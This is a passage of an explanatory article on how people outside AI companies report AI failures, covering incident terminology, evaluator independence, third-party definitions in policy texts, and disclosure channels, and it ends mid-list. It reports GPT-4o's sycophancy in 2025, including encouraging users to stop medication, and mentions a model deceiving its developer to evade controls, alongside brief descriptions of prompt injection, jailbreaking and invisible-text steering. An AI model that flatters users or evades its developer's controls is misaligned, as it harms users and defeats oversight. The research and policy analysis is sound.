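# Reporting AI failures from outside: who counts as a third party, and whether outsiders can do it

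## What is an AI failure report, and why are reports from outside the company needed?

An AI failure report is an account of something an AI system did wrong, or could do wrong, which a person gives to someone who may be able to act on it. It can be a form on a company's website, an email to a security team, an entry in a public database or a complaint to a regulator. Companies that build AI systems test them before release and monitor them automatically afterwards, but customers, researchers, journalists, and members of the public who bear the consequences also see them fail. Systematic incident monitoring has helped make aviation, nuclear power and healthcare safer. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that AI still lacks the institutions for it.

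### The people along the supply chain

Many people encounter an AI model through a product sold by a company that didn't train the model. For example, one company trains a language model, and a second uses it to build software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the written record. A hospital buys the software, and its doctors use it. The patient talks during the appointment and later takes the medicine listed in the note.

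Both companies are developers, one of a model and the other of a product. The hospital is a deployer, meaning an organisation that puts someone else's AI system to use. The doctor is a user. The patient is an affected non-user: she never touches the software and may not know its name, yet she is the one who falls ill if the note is wrong. (Laws and company policies disagree over which of these people are "third parties".)

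Each of them sees a different part of a failure. The model's developer may see only a request that its servers answered normally. The doctor sees a plausible note that lists the patient's tablets as daily, but the patient knows she takes them every other day. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a note-taking product that tends to make mistakes when patients must take medicines on a schedule.

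### Five words for what goes wrong

People who write about AI failures use five overlapping terms, and the same faulty product can illustrate all of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | A condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not harm has occurred | The product often garbles medicines that patients take on a schedule |
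| Incident | A real event in which an AI system contributed to harm, loss or a policy violation | A patient follows a garbled note, takes a double dose and falls ill |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A pharmacist spots the double dose and rings the doctor |
| Hazard | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident | Doctors on a busy ward sign the drafts without reading them |
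| Vulnerability | A weakness that someone could exploit | Invisible text in a referral letter can change what the product writes |

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a code change at Microsoft that removes certain characters that are invisible on screen but that a language model still processes. An attacker could have used them to steer the model's answer.

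"Flaw" is the broadest of the five terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared reporting form, uses it for any issue, malicious or accidental, whether or not it has caused harm yet. The paper defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" in the same words and distinguishes them by profession, with safety engineers using "hazard" and security professionals using "vulnerability".

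The line between harm and near harm matters more to someone with something to report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an AI hazard (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). The pharmacist's catch is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definition, but it would count as an incident in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures whose definition includes "near harm".

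Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find the same split in law. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has happened. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also covers some events before harm occurs, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Sidhu and colleagues add that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also leave open the unsettled question of whether the same note-taking error in forty hospitals counts as one incident or forty.

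### From observation to publication

Suppose the patient takes the double dose and feels ill. The first step in reporting the failure is observation, which requires her to work out that the note was wrong and that software drafted it. She may instead blame the pharmacy or herself, and the failure could then go unreported.

The second step is submitting the report. Perset and colleagues want a common framework under which anyone can report an incident, but people must first know where to send the report. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations and found that many researchers who look for AI flaws did not know about existing reporting options, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A patient is presumably even less likely to know about them. She would most likely complain to the hospital, which may or may not pass the complaint to the product company, which may or may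 not pass it to the model's developer.

The next step is triage, which means sorting incoming reports by validity and urgency so that each one reaches whoever can act on it. The supply chain makes this harder. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it and the location, none of which the patient could supply. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the 12 reporting systems the researchers compared collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

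Even inside one company, reports from people are handled less smoothly than automated alerts. Chen and colleagues found that at Microsoft, 14.3% of the generative AI incidents that people raised had to change teams, compared with 9.3% of those that monitors detected. The incidents that people raised also took longer to resolve. This is partly because an automated alert names the failing service in its title and often links to a troubleshooting guide, while a person's complaint usually includes neither.

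Then somebody has to fix the problem, and whoever receives the report may not be able to. The hospital can warn its doctors, and the product company can change the instructions it sends to the model, but only the model's developer can retrain it. A fix may also leave the cause in place. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious generative AI incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of the incidents by changing code. More often they went back to an earlier version or improvised a fix for the symptom, and in 10.0% of cases customers or partners fixed the problem on their side.

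Publication is the last step, and it often never happens. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to pool those reports or make them public. Public databases rely largely on news coverage, which favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harm. If the product company quietly corrects the medication error, a hospital using a rival product built on the same model learns nothing from it.

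### What a company's own checks miss

Large AI providers look for failures themselves, using several layers of software. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs in real time, slower classifiers that re-examine suspicious exchanges, and periodic reviews of stored logs. These tools work well on signals that someone has specified in advance, such as a jump in error rates or a banned kind of content, but a fluent, polite note with the wrong dose triggers neither of those signals.

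OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Users complained in public, and Dai and colleagues recount examples in which the model encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the older version, which took about 24 hours.

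The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small number of users and measured their reactions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the update because of the favourable results. It later said this was the wrong call.

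OpenAI also had plenty of data from users. The update had introduced a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and the company believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. People on social media were describing answers that were bad for them, which a thumbs-up can't record because it only shows that a person liked an answer.

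The role of those complaints in the withdrawal is harder to establish. Dai and colleagues credit them directly, saying that OpenAI noticed because enough people posted about the same problem. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) also places the withdrawal after "widespread reports" of flattery and of support for delusions. OpenAI's account is vaguer and mentions "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", although in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company thanked everyone who had spoken up. The complaints came before the decision and very probably hastened it, but OpenAI was also watching its own data that weekend.

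The episode was also an unusually easy case for outsiders, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, the fault affected nearly all of them, and the screenshots were funny. Dai and colleagues point out that many serious flaws affect a small group of people in ways that nobody would share for entertainment. A note-taking product that garbles medication schedules has this kind of flaw.

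### How often people catch what monitors miss

The GPT-4o update is one case. The best source on how often people, rather than automated monitors, report failures is a study by Chen and colleagues of Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. The records covered services such as Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to GPT models. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. Of the people's reports, 6.6% were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of the monitors' alerts.

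Sidhu and colleagues rightly cite the 38.3% as evidence of systemic gaps in automated coverage, but the figure doesn't measure what outsiders contribute. Chen and colleagues describe the people as "engineers and customers" and don't give separate figures for the two. The engineers may well have been Microsoft's own staff. The customers include businesses that pay for the service and can open a support ticket, but neither group includes the patient in the hospital.

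Most of the incidents were also unlike hers. Among the serious ones the researchers examined closely, 49.8% involved slow or failing service and 35.7% involved failed deployments. The other 14.5% involved a model that ran normally but returned bad output, or a content filter that malfunctioned. The researchers write that users often identified these, but they give no figure. Nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, and many of the monitors were adapted from tools for older kinds of software, so Microsoft may have narrowed the gap since early 2024.

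Studies of public incidents give far higher figures for outsiders. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 failures from the AI Incident Database and found that internal monitoring had detected 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases brought the other 456 to light. But the database contains only failures that became public, and the researchers warn that it probably under-represents those that companies found and fixed in private. The sample therefore probably overstates the share of failures that outsiders find, and the 5% is weak evidence of how many failures companies catch.

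In 19 of the 36 verifiable public incidents in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), no monitoring alert fired, and the failure was discovered through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Some of those audits and reviews may have been internal. Infrastructure failures, by contrast, were discovered within minutes or hours.

Outsiders do not always report AI failures. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found too little reporting from both developers and users.

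### What companies tell investors

If companies described their AI failures in official documents, the public would depend less on outside reports. Companies listed in the United States must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, plus a notice after certain major events. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether known AI incidents appear in these filings. They matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 listed companies and searched each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident.

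The company identified the incident in its filings in four of the 307 cases, and mentioned only a related lawsuit or investigation in three more. For 278 incidents, the filings held only general language about the risks of that kind of technology or harm, and for 22 the researchers found nothing related. The general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. To check their searches, the researchers read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found no disclosure that they had missed.

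Companies seem to include an incident in their filings when it involves money or litigation. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million connected with restructuring Cruise, its driverless-car company.

The low count is not evidence that the companies broke the law. Securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and no general US rule required them to report AI incidents in those years. The researchers also did not search company blogs or press releases. OpenAI, for example, explained the GPT-4o update on a blog, though it was not among the 21 companies. Still, the sample included 57 incidents in which generative AI made errors, the category closest to a garbled medical note, and the companies did not identify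 any of these incidents or their legal consequences in the filings.

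## Who counts as an external third party?

"Third party" has two main meanings in writing about AI. In auditing and model testing, it means an independent specialist who examines a system, usually by arrangement. In policy texts on reporting, it means almost anyone outside the company who comes across a problem. The patient with the garbled medication note is a third party only in this looser sense. A company that hires a specialist firm to test its model can truthfully say it works with third parties, even if the patient has nowhere to send her complaint.

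### First, second and third parties

Auditors classify an audit by who carries it out. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which studies what AI oversight could learn from finance, healthcare and other regulated fields, describes three types. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner examines the product or hires someone to do so, usually to check that the supplier has kept to the contract. In a third-party audit, "ostensibly independent parties" examine the product, typically against standards set beforehand.

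In the hospital example, the product company's tests of its own note-taking software would be a first-party audit, and the hospital's checks on whether the software met the contract would be a second-party audit. A regulator that examined the software before it went on sale would be a third party. Raji and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration's audits of medical AI tools as an example.

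Their other example is Facebook, which engaged the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. By convention this was a third-party audit, even though Facebook had engaged the auditor. Raji and colleagues therefore also distinguish internal from external oversight. Oversight is external only if the people who carry it out have no direct employment or contractual tie to the company. A consultant the company hires may be a third party without being external. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that other writers treat "third-party" and "external" as synonyms, and they recommend looking at who chose the auditor, who pays, and what the auditor is allowed to see.

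Raji and colleagues credit journalists, academics and campaigning nonprofits with some of the most striking discoveries of bias and harm in AI systems, yet auditors don't conventionally regard this work as auditing. Hired consultants do count as auditors, though their findings can be less reliable. The researchers cite conflicting accounts of an audit that the consultancy ORCAA performed for HireVue, a seller of AI hiring tools, as evidence that a company can distort a consultant's work when it controls publication.

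### How independent does an evaluator have to be?

AI companies mostly use "third party" in the auditors' sense. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes third-party assessments in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations or safety claims. OpenAI similarly presents third-party evaluations as additional evidence for claims about what its models can do and how well its safeguards work. These evaluators start from a company's claim, whereas the patient starts from a wrong dose, which may have nothing to do with anything the company claimed.

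Some evaluators have tried to write down what independence requires. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, founded and chairs the forum. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and a checklist.

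Under AEF-1, the company that provides the system must not have had "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor of the provider holds in the evaluator. One question on the checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the provider or a direct competitor.

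In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the word "simultaneously" leaves out past and prospective ties to the company. Someone who left the company last month, just finished a consulting job there or is waiting for a job offer can still answer no on the checklist. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, answered no in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic although one of its evaluators was discussing a job with the company. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The criticism of the checklist seems to me only partly right, since Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures.

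The talks were public, then, but the checklist question had failed to catch them.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars control of an evaluator by the company under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by that company's rivals. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, an AI research company, would assess it from inside. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the assessment. The public announcements do not indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so this example illustrates a gap in the rule and is not evidence of a biased assessment.

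The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), concerns evaluators who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. Its signatories want no leading AI company to own or govern the evaluators' organisations, or to have other significant business with them. They would also forbid any payment that depends on the findings, which would still allow a flat fee.

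Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR is funded by donations, but the companies it evaluates have given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which developers meter a model's use. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form. An evaluator that wants to keep its access therefore has a reason to soften its criticism, whoever funds it. Bak-Coleman makes the same point about AEF-1, and it is hard to see how any checklist could remove the problem while developers are free to refuse access.

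Access has become much deeper. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic considers evaluators independent if they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the agreements that usually govern this work, which could include secrecy terms, company-managed devices, activity logs and limits on taking copies away. It warns that the evaluator's independence could be undermined if the developer has too much control over access, notes or records. Under Raji and colleagues' strict definition, such an agreement alone would make the evaluator internal.

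### Four policy texts and no definition

Governments have mostly used "third party" in the looser sense when writing about reports. In July 2023, seven AI companies made a voluntary commitment at the White House to encourage "third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". They named bounties, contests and prizes as ways to do this, which suggests that the drafters had skilled researchers in mind rather than patients. But the wording doesn't exclude patients, and the companies had promised outside testing by experts in a separate commitment.

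The G7 governments borrowed much of this language for the code of conduct they issued that October under the Hiroshima Process, their joint effort on advanced AI. They encouraged developers to facilitate "third-party and user discovery and reporting", which lists users separately from third parties. They also wanted reporting mechanisms to be "accessible to a diverse set of stakeholders", where appropriate.

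The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI groups people differently. Developers that sign it commit to making it easier for "downstream modifiers, downstream providers, users, and other third parties" to report relevant information about serious incidents. A downstream provider builds a product on someone else's model, and a downstream modifier alters the model itself. The word "other" makes all of these groups third parties, including paying business customers and ordinary users.

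California's SB 53 uses "third party" for outside evaluators, but not for people who report incidents. Developers must disclose the part these evaluators play in assessing catastrophic risks. The law also instructs the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a mechanism through which a developer or "a member of the public" can report a critical safety incident. The law defines "frontier developer" and "critical safety incident" but leaves "member of the public" to its ordinary meaning. None of the four texts defines "third party".

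The European code therefore treats an ordinary user as a third party, the G7 code apparently does not, and California treats the user as a member of the public. The vagueness probably matters most for the voluntary texts, because each company can decide whose reports it meant to invite. A company that accepts reports only from vetted security researchers could argue that it has kept its 2023 promise.

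European officials treat evaluators as a separate group with its own entry requirements. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence such evaluators need. Nobody has proposed qualifications for the "users, and other third parties" who report incidents. More recently, companies including Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By Anthropic's account, they pledged in it to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge concerns evaluators a company chooses, so a company could honour it without accepting any reports from the public.

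### Ten people on the borderline

Much of the confusion comes from treating several questions as one. The first two are whether the developer employs the person and whether it pays them, which it can do without employing them. The third is whether a contract or secrecy agreement limits what the person can disclose, which can be true even if they are unpaid. The fourth is whether they have privileged access, meaning they can see things the public cannot, such as an unreleased model or internal logs. The last two are whether they use the system and whether it has harmed them, and either can be true without the other.

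The table applies these tests to ten people, assuming the usual arrangement in each case. "Developer" means the company that built the underlying model. The last column shows who would count as external if any direct employment or contractual tie to the developer disqualified a person.

| Person | Employed by developer | Paid by developer | Contract or secrecy agreement with developer | Privileged access | Uses the system | Harmed by it | External on the strict test |
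|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid red-teamer (someone who attacks a model to find its faults) under a secrecy agreement | No | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes, to test it | No | No |
| Data-labelling contractor | No | Often through a supplier | Often through a supplier | Some | For work | Possibly | Unclear |
| Former employee | Not now | Not now, but may hold shares | Secrecy terms may continue | No, but remembers it | Possibly | Possibly | Unclear |
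| Company building on the model | No | No, it pays the developer | Yes | Logs of its own product | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Cloud host | No | Yes | Yes | To the infrastructure | Not necessarily | Rarely | No |
| Nurse whose hospital uses the product | No | No | No, only with the hospital | No | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Ordinary user | No | No | Terms of use | No | Yes | Possibly | Depends on the terms of use |
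| Harmed non-user | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Journalist | No | No | No | No | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Firm attacked by an AI agent | No | No | Not necessarily | Logs of its own servers | Not necessarily | Yes | Usually |

The strict test cannot be the right one for reporting, as the row for the ordinary user shows. Anyone who opens a chatbot account accepts terms of use, which are a contract, so a literal reading would exclude nearly all of the product's users. Raji and colleagues designed the distinction for auditors, whose contracts determine what they may examine and publish. A sensible test for reporters would be whether a contract stops them from speaking or pays them to look for faults.

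The paid red-teamer is the hardest case to classify. The developer sets her task, receives her findings through the project and may control what she publishes. For a reader of her report, she is effectively working for the developer during that job, even though she isn't on the payroll and the company may call her work external testing. If she later finds a fault while using the finished product at home, she is in much the same position as any other user, except for whatever her confidentiality agreement still forbids.

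Data-labelling contractors rate a model's answers or write examples for its training, often as employees of a supplier. They may notice faults early because they see outputs that the public does not. If the developer's internal channel is open only to its own staff, and its public form asks for the name of a released product, neither is suitable for reporting those faults. Former employees have a similar difficulty because they can no longer use the internal channel but may still have to keep what they saw confidential.

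The company building on the model and the cloud host, which rents out the computers the model runs on, are close business partners of the developer, but they can know things the developer doesn't. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident may be scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, with none of them able to see everything. A rule that excluded these companies because they have a contract with the developer would lose some of the best-documented reports.

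A firm that an AI agent has attacked may have no relationship with the developer. It has records of what happened on its own servers, which the developer cannot see, but it may not know at first whose model was responsible. The nurse's position is closer to the patient's. She sees the faulty notes but has no contract with the model's developer or the product company, and her employer may expect her to report problems to the hospital first.

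### What depends on the label

The label can decide whether a person may use a reporting channel. In California, the nurse and the patient both count as members of the public, so they can use the state's mechanism if the event is serious enough. Neither could use a bounty open only to approved researchers. Even an open form can leave people out through its choice of questions. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the European Commission's incident template focuses narrowly on users when covering who was affected, while the OECD's framework includes more groups, such as children, trade unions and businesses. The patient isn't a user, so her injury would fit the OECD's framework better.

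Whether someone counts as a third party can also determine whether they have to report. Sidhu and colleagues find that the legal duties fall on organisations that develop, provide or deploy AI systems, while proposals for private individuals, researchers, journalists and watchdogs rely on voluntary reports. Under California's law, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the patient has no duty to report. A company that builds on another's model may have its own duties under the AI Act and also be one of the "third parties" who can report to the model's developer.

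Legal protection varies from group to group too, and being called a third party does not confer any by itself.

Calling an assessment "third-party" has its greatest effect on how much people believe the findings, but readers learn more from knowing who chose and paid the assessor. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The label reassures readers that someone else did the grading, but the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies still select the vendors who perform these assessments.

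Independence matters much less for a person reporting a failure than for an evaluator. The patient has an obvious interest in the matter, a firm that was attacked may want compensation, and a rival developer might enjoy seeing a competitor embarrassed. Their motives are a reason to check what they report, which the recipient can often do by looking at logs or trying to reproduce the fault. An evaluator who declares a model safe has to be trusted more, because the evidence may be confidential and outsiders may be unable to repeat the work. Applying AEF-1's conditions to reporters would exclude people because the failure had affected them.

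### Wide or narrow?

The main argument for a wide definition is that it would bring in reports of more incidents. Sidhu and colleagues write that finding some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, depends entirely on reports from the people affected. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software. Its developers naturally focus on the police officers who use it, while the residents whose safety it affects may want something quite different. If only users could report problems, the police could do so but those residents could not.

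Official testers can miss things as well. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition systems, but for years did not measure how their accuracy differed between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it started doing so only after Gender Shades, an outside audit associated with the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaigning group. The institute had overlooked that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. This is good evidence against relying on one approved tester, but weaker evidence for inviting everybody, because the people behind Gender Shades were skilled researchers.

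*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues for including researchers and civil society groups in European AI audits, partly because they can guard against audits that give false assurance. They can also question the standards, which an auditor hired to apply them has little reason to do. A short list of approved outsiders would probably leave out groups that already have little say. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites research showing that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's social effects.

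The case for a narrow definition starts with the quality of reports. Sidhu and colleagues warn that widening the scope of mandatory reporting may increase the burden on authorities, particularly where staff must review reports by hand. The same worry applies to opening a channel to more people. Sidhu and colleagues also note that little work exists on helping the public overcome its limited technical knowledge. People's reports at Microsoft had a low rate of false alarms, but engineers and cloud customers made those reports, so we can infer little from them about the general public.

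Security is another reason for caution. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A developer that wants an outsider to inspect such material needs to know who the person is and what they will do with it. Outsiders also need to be accountable. Nobody can hold an anonymous complainant to account, but an evaluator with a name, a contract and published methods has a reputation to lose, and others can hold it to a standard. Nearly all the audit programmes that Raji and colleagues surveyed in other fields had specific standards and rules.

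These are good reasons to be selective about who may inspect a company's secrets or certify that its model is safe, but much weaker reasons to restrict who may submit a report, since a person can describe a wrong dose without doing either. The two sides conflict mainly when a law or company uses one definition for both purposes. A wide definition for submitting reports and a narrow one for confidential access would address most of each side's concerns.

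The remaining disagreement is about volume. A company or authority loses little by accepting reports from anyone if it can sort through many poor ones with little effort. Otherwise, important reports may wait behind trivial ones, and limiting who can report could lead to more repairs. How easily it can sort reports depends on its staff and the design of the reporting form, so a definition of "third party" can't settle the disagreement.

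Funding further complicates the narrow option. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support for independent assessment as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse that would both accredit and fund evaluators. Either could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they examine, though a company-financed fund would need rules to stop the companies from steering it. Bak-Coleman (2026) complains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's members already share funders and former staff with the industry. If those organisations became the only recognised third parties, the public would rely on a small and closely connected group.

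### Who reports and who runs the system

A "third-party reporting system" can mean one that takes reports from third parties or one that a third party runs. Dai and colleagues distinguish the people who report from the organisation that collects the reports. The people who report are the "affected population", which can include a chatbot user's loved ones, a doctor's patients or a bank's loan applicants. The organisation can be a first, second or third party, as in auditing. OpenAI would be a first party if it collected complaints about ChatGPT, a hospital would be a second party if it collected complaints about the note-taking software it uses, and a nonprofit would be a third party if it collected complaints from people denied loans by a bank's algorithm.

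The same person may report in each case, but what happens next differs. OpenAI could withdraw a faulty model, and the hospital could warn its doctors. The nonprofit controls neither the algorithm nor the bank, but it could gather evidence for a discrimination case. Organizations that are independent of the developer usually can't fix anything directly. The US system for reporting vaccine side effects is a partial exception, because the government agencies that run it can investigate further and alert the public.

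Whoever runs a reporting system also decides who may report to it, and can leave out some of the people affected. Dai and colleagues include patients among the people whom a note-taking product affects, but in their example of a hospital's reporting system for such a product, the reports come from the healthcare workers who use the product. The doctor could report the garbled schedule to that system, but the patient who took the double dose would have to persuade the doctor to report it for her.

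## Is there a channel an outsider can find and use?

Three obstacles can stop an outsider from telling a company that its AI has failed. The company may have no reporting channel, meaning a form, address or portal that someone there reads. It may have one that outsiders can't find, or a well-known one that doesn't accept the kind of problem they have seen. The patient with the garbled medication note could face all three, because several companies are involved in the software and each has its own reporting arrangements.

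### Companies with no channel

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, counted how many AI companies give outsiders a way to report security problems. They took 264 companies from nine product categories listed by Gartner, a technology research firm, such as model providers, generative AI apps, code assistants and data science platforms. They looked for each company's policy in security.txt files, where websites give their security contacts, and on HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, which host bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for valid reports). They also searched the web and checked the companies' own sites.

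They found no channel, not even a security email address, at 96 of the 264 companies (36%). About 40% of the 264 ran a bug bounty. Another 16% had an unpaid vulnerability disclosure policy, which is a published statement of what security reports a company accepts and how to send them. The other 21 companies gave only a contact address or something equally brief.

The researchers say they may have missed some channels, and two of the 96 companies appeared to have shut down. But the researchers checked at least three places for each company, and an outsider with a single problem to report is unlikely to search harder.

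Only 8% of the companies that build the underlying models had no channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot, which would make a channel less urgent.

Piao and colleagues compare the 64% of AI companies that had some channel with a market research firm's finding that 72% of Fortune 100 companies, the largest in the United States, run bug bounties. This comparison makes the AI companies look better than they should, because only 40% of them had bug bounties. But many of the AI companies are young and small, so the difference may have more to do with size than with AI.

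### Finding the right form

The channels that exist are not well known, even among people who test AI systems. The AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted were often unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. They were also less likely than software security experts to know of coordinators, neutral bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University that receive a report and pass it to the companies affected. Longpre and colleagues don't say how many people were unaware, and most of the organisations they consulted were North American or European.

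Longpre and colleagues also compared 12 reporting systems in detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run four of them, and security bodies, incident databases and similar organisations run the rest. Only three let people report anonymously: Anthropic's form, the CERT Coordination Center's form and the AI Incident Database. Nine had some way to make a report public, and eight shared reports with other organisations.

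The forms also vary widely in length. OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a register of attacks on AI systems, has 53. The number of compulsory fields varies less, from 4 on OpenAI's form to as many as 20 on the incident form of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. MITRE requires 15 of its 53. People who file reports told the researchers they wanted short forms, while people who receive reports wanted more detail, so neither the shortest nor the longest form is obviously right.

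A bigger problem for a newcomer may be choosing between several channels at the same company. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, according to Longpre and colleagues, and some of OpenAI's channels overlap. Anthropic has given out two addresses for much the same purpose. An archived copy of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* from December 2025 sends people with safety concerns to a user safety mailbox, while its bug bounty rules of May 2026 send them to a mailbox for model bugs.

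Outsiders can follow a company's own instructions for reporting an error and still struggle to find the right channel. In *Just trying to help report errors*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a new customer describes a refused image request. The error message said the customer could contact OpenAI's help site and quote a reference number if the refusal seemed wrong. The customer, who wanted to help the company, went there and found no form. Another member explained that people usually had to use the support chat in the corner of the page. This is one person's experience.

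Longpre and colleagues looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and some have changed since. In May 2026, for instance, Anthropic (2026) closed its older disclosure programme to new reports and moved everyone to its bug bounty. A single entry point should be easier to find, though people following old links have to notice the change.

### Problems that the channels refuse

Piao and colleagues found that only 48 of the 264 companies, or 18%, referred to AI problems in their policies. They listed each kind of problem these policies named and recorded whether the company accepted reports of it. The percentages below are shares of this small number of mentions, not of all 264 companies.

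| Kind of problem | Mentions in policies | Mentions that accept it | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (text that hijacks a model when it reads it) | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 11 | 3 | 27% |
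| Hallucination (a model's invented or false statements) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but one in seven is 14%. With numbers this small, a single company can change a percentage a great deal. It is still fairly clear that companies usually accept problems that resemble traditional security weaknesses or threaten their own property, and often refuse those about what a model tells people. The patient's garbled note would fall under hallucination or harmful output.

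Of the companies that refused, seven argued that the behaviour was normal for a language model, eight wanted more evidence of a security impact, and five objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce the problem consistently. Google pointed out that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI argued that such problems don't suit a bug bounty because they are not separate faults that engineers can fix directly.

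These are reasonable objections to paying for every jailbreak, but weaker reasons to turn away reports of a wrong dose, which can injure someone even if engineers can't reproduce it on demand.

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 companies into three profiles:

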